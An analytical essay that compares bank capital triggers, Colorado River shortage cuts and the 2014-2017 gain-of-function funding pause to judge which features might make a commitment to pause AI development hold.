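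The weakness of the capital-based trigger showed again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO found that both had strong capital measures in 2022. Supervisors had recorded concerns as early as 2018 but had taken no enforcement action, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The two failures may cost the insurance fund about $22.5bn. GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider additional triggers. After the 2023 failures, it recommended that Congress consider requiring triggers not based on capital, as it noted in November 2024.

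### Water cuts that held until the rules ran out

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. Under guidelines from 2007, the federal Bureau of Reclamation forecasts the level of Lake Mead, a reservoir on the river, every August. If the forecast is below set levels, the bureau declares a shortage for the following year, and the rules specify how much water each state loses. In 2019, before anyone had lost water under these rules, the states agreed to add further cuts, whereas Congress had loosened its deficit targets.

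The bureau declared the first shortage in August 2021 and a deeper one a year later. The second cut Arizona's supply by 592,000 acre-feet, according to Axios' *Unprecedented shortage forces new water cuts on Colorado River* (2022). (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Grist puts that at 21% of Arizona's water from the lake. Nevada lost 8%, Mexico lost 7%, and California, the largest user, lost nothing. Arizona had accepted a lower priority than California in 1968 to get federal approval for a canal.

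Because the tiers were known in advance, water users could prepare for them. In *Colorado River Shortage Preparedness*, the Arizona Department of Water Resources credits years of cooperation among cities, tribes and farmers, though it is describing its own work. The shortage for 2026 was milder than the one for 2023. Know Your Water News attributes this to the mandatory cuts and voluntary conservation, some of it paid.

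But the river's flow was falling faster than water use. In August 2026 the two largest reservoirs held 12.5 million acre-feet, their lowest combined total since Lake Powell, the upper one, began to fill in 1963. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) concludes that current agreements "have not sufficiently reduced risk".

The rules also expire this year, and the seven states could not agree on new ones. Arizona's water director, Tom Buschatzke, had expected trouble when talks about a replacement began. "People dig in," he said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Colorado River, hit by drought, needs more help, report says*. On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department imposed a plan. *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the plan requires Arizona, California and Nevada to use 1.25 million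 acre-feet less in each of the next two years, and requires no cuts from the four states upstream.

Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026). The two-year total follows a proposal from the three downstream states, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). The ten-year framework behind it allows much deeper cuts. Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet, or 71%, and sued within days (Heath, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, 2026). Arizona joined the lawsuit in October, arguing that the plan would devastate its economy (Myskow, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*, 2026).

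### How a pause on virus research ended

In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the NIH promised a review of the risks and benefits to help the government write new rules for funding such work.

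The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years later, once those rules were ready. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), publishing the rules was a condition for lifting the pause. Under the rules, an independent panel would assess each proposal for research on the most dangerous kinds of virus before the government considered funding it. The condition required a review process to exist, but nobody had to show that the research had become safe. A company that had promised to pause would probably prefer this kind of condition because it is easier to meet than proof of safety.

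The pause also caused little disruption. It halted 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and NIH later exempted about half of them. Researchers did not abandon the field either. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the field's best-known scientists, planned to propose the experiments he had been unable to do. This is mild evidence that paused work can restart, although university laboratories depend much less on investors' confidence than AI companies do.

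Deciding which experiments to pause was harder. In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know describes an informal NIH committee that advised on which projects met the definition. Critics still dispute the committee's decision to let some coronavirus work continue. The new rules did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced those rules.

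### Five features that may help a commitment last

Officials kept to the bank rule and the river tiers longer than politicians kept to the deficit targets, the EU pact or the Medicare formula. Five differences might explain why, but each has at least one exception.

**An external measure.** Anyone can see how high Lake Mead is, whereas from 1987 the deficit forecast that determined whether spending cuts were triggered came from the president's own staff. But a clear measure is not enough. Germany's deficit was plainly above 3% and Medicare's spending was on record, yet politicians put off the agreed consequences. A clear measure can also miss the danger, as capital did at Silicon Valley Bank. A good measure does prevent people from pretending that nothing has happened, which Schelling expected them to find tempting. For AI, this is a reason to have someone other than the developer run the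 test and publish the result.

The EU procedure stopped because ministers had to vote for the next step and too few did. Automatic cuts avoid that problem because they happen unless someone blocks them. But the Medicare cuts were automatic, and Congress blocked them 17 times. In 2011 the EU made its fines harder to block, so that a fine recommended by the Commission would stand unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. When Spain and Portugal became liable in 2016, the Commission itself recommended a fine of zero. Automatic triggers are therefore most useful against indecision and do much less against a majority that wants to avoid the cost. They can still improve the bargain, as the freeze in doctors' pay suggests.

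Some of these commitments begin with small steps and move to larger ones. Bank regulators start by restricting a bank's growth, and the first tier of cuts on the Colorado River took less water than the second. The Medicare formula also began with a small cut, but each time Congress overrode a cut the next one grew, until no Congress would have carried it out. An AI commitment could avoid this by cancelling a missed step instead of adding it to the next, but then there would be no penalty for missing one. Small steps can also be too small. The states on the Colorado made every cut the tiers required, and the reservoirs kept falling.

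**Losses shared by prior agreement.** The Colorado River states knew years ahead what each would lose in each shortage tier. Germany's coal companies and Pacific coast trawler owners also accepted closures on terms settled beforehand. But Gramm-Rudman-Hollings divided its cuts in advance too, equally between defence and domestic spending, and Congress still avoided most of them. The river states could not agree again once they had larger losses to divide. An agreement to share losses may last only while the losses stay close to what the parties expected when they made it.

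**Officials have one less reason to delay when the losses fall on others.** Bank regulators don't lose their own money when they close a bank, while the EU's ministers were voting on a punishment they might one day face. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had nothing obvious to lose from acting, yet they spent years recording problems without forcing the bank to fix them. An independent official may still fear being blamed for starting a crisis. Courts may also reject the arrangement, as the Supreme Court did when it removed the comptroller general's role, so Congress would need to check that it could legally give an AI trigger to an independent body.

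A simpler explanation is that rules hold when the people who lose from them are weak. Regulators closed hundreds of small banks but rescued some large ones. Portugal broke the 3% deficit limit before Germany and France did, and brought its deficit down under the same procedure that ministers later suspended for the two larger countries. Farmers in central Arizona took much of the first water cut, while doctors across the country could lobby Congress. The main exception is 1986, when automatic cuts took 4.9% from defence programmes with many powerful supporters, and Congress voted to keep the cuts even after the Supreme Court struck down the procedure behind them. If this explanation is right, good design helps less than ensuring that a pause does not hurt too many influential people at once.

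### Why the comparison proves little by itself

Six cases that people remember because they went very well or very badly can't establish a general rule. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can easily find a feature that seems to separate the successes from the failures. It is also debatable which cases count as successes. The deficit targets failed as targets but helped produce a budget deal, and bank regulators followed their rule but still lost almost $60bn.

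All of these rules also applied to things people already depended on. None tested the best argument for committing early to an AI pause, that a halt will cost less if users expect it and prepare. The increase in bank capital and Arizona's preparations offer some support for this argument, but both involved long-established institutions with years of warning.

Missing a deficit target was also easier to recover from than a serious AI accident might be, since Congress could try again the following year. Higher stakes might make officials more willing to enforce an AI trigger, but they might also make a false alarm harder to forgive if the halt had been very expensive.

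AI triggers would also be harder to measure. Lake levels and deficits can be compared from year to year, but tests of what an AI model can do go out of date within months. Banking is probably the closest case, because some banks' capital levels also looked reassuring until shortly before they failed, and regulators were still relying on capital 12 years after GAO recommended adding other triggers.

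Most of the cases had a single government in charge. When the river states failed to agree, for example, the Interior Department could impose a plan and let them sue. The EU pact is the only one of the six that depended mainly on governments enforcing a rule against each other, and it did not hold when two of the largest members broke the limit together. A pause agreed between the United States and China would have only two members and no higher authority that could impose a plan on them.
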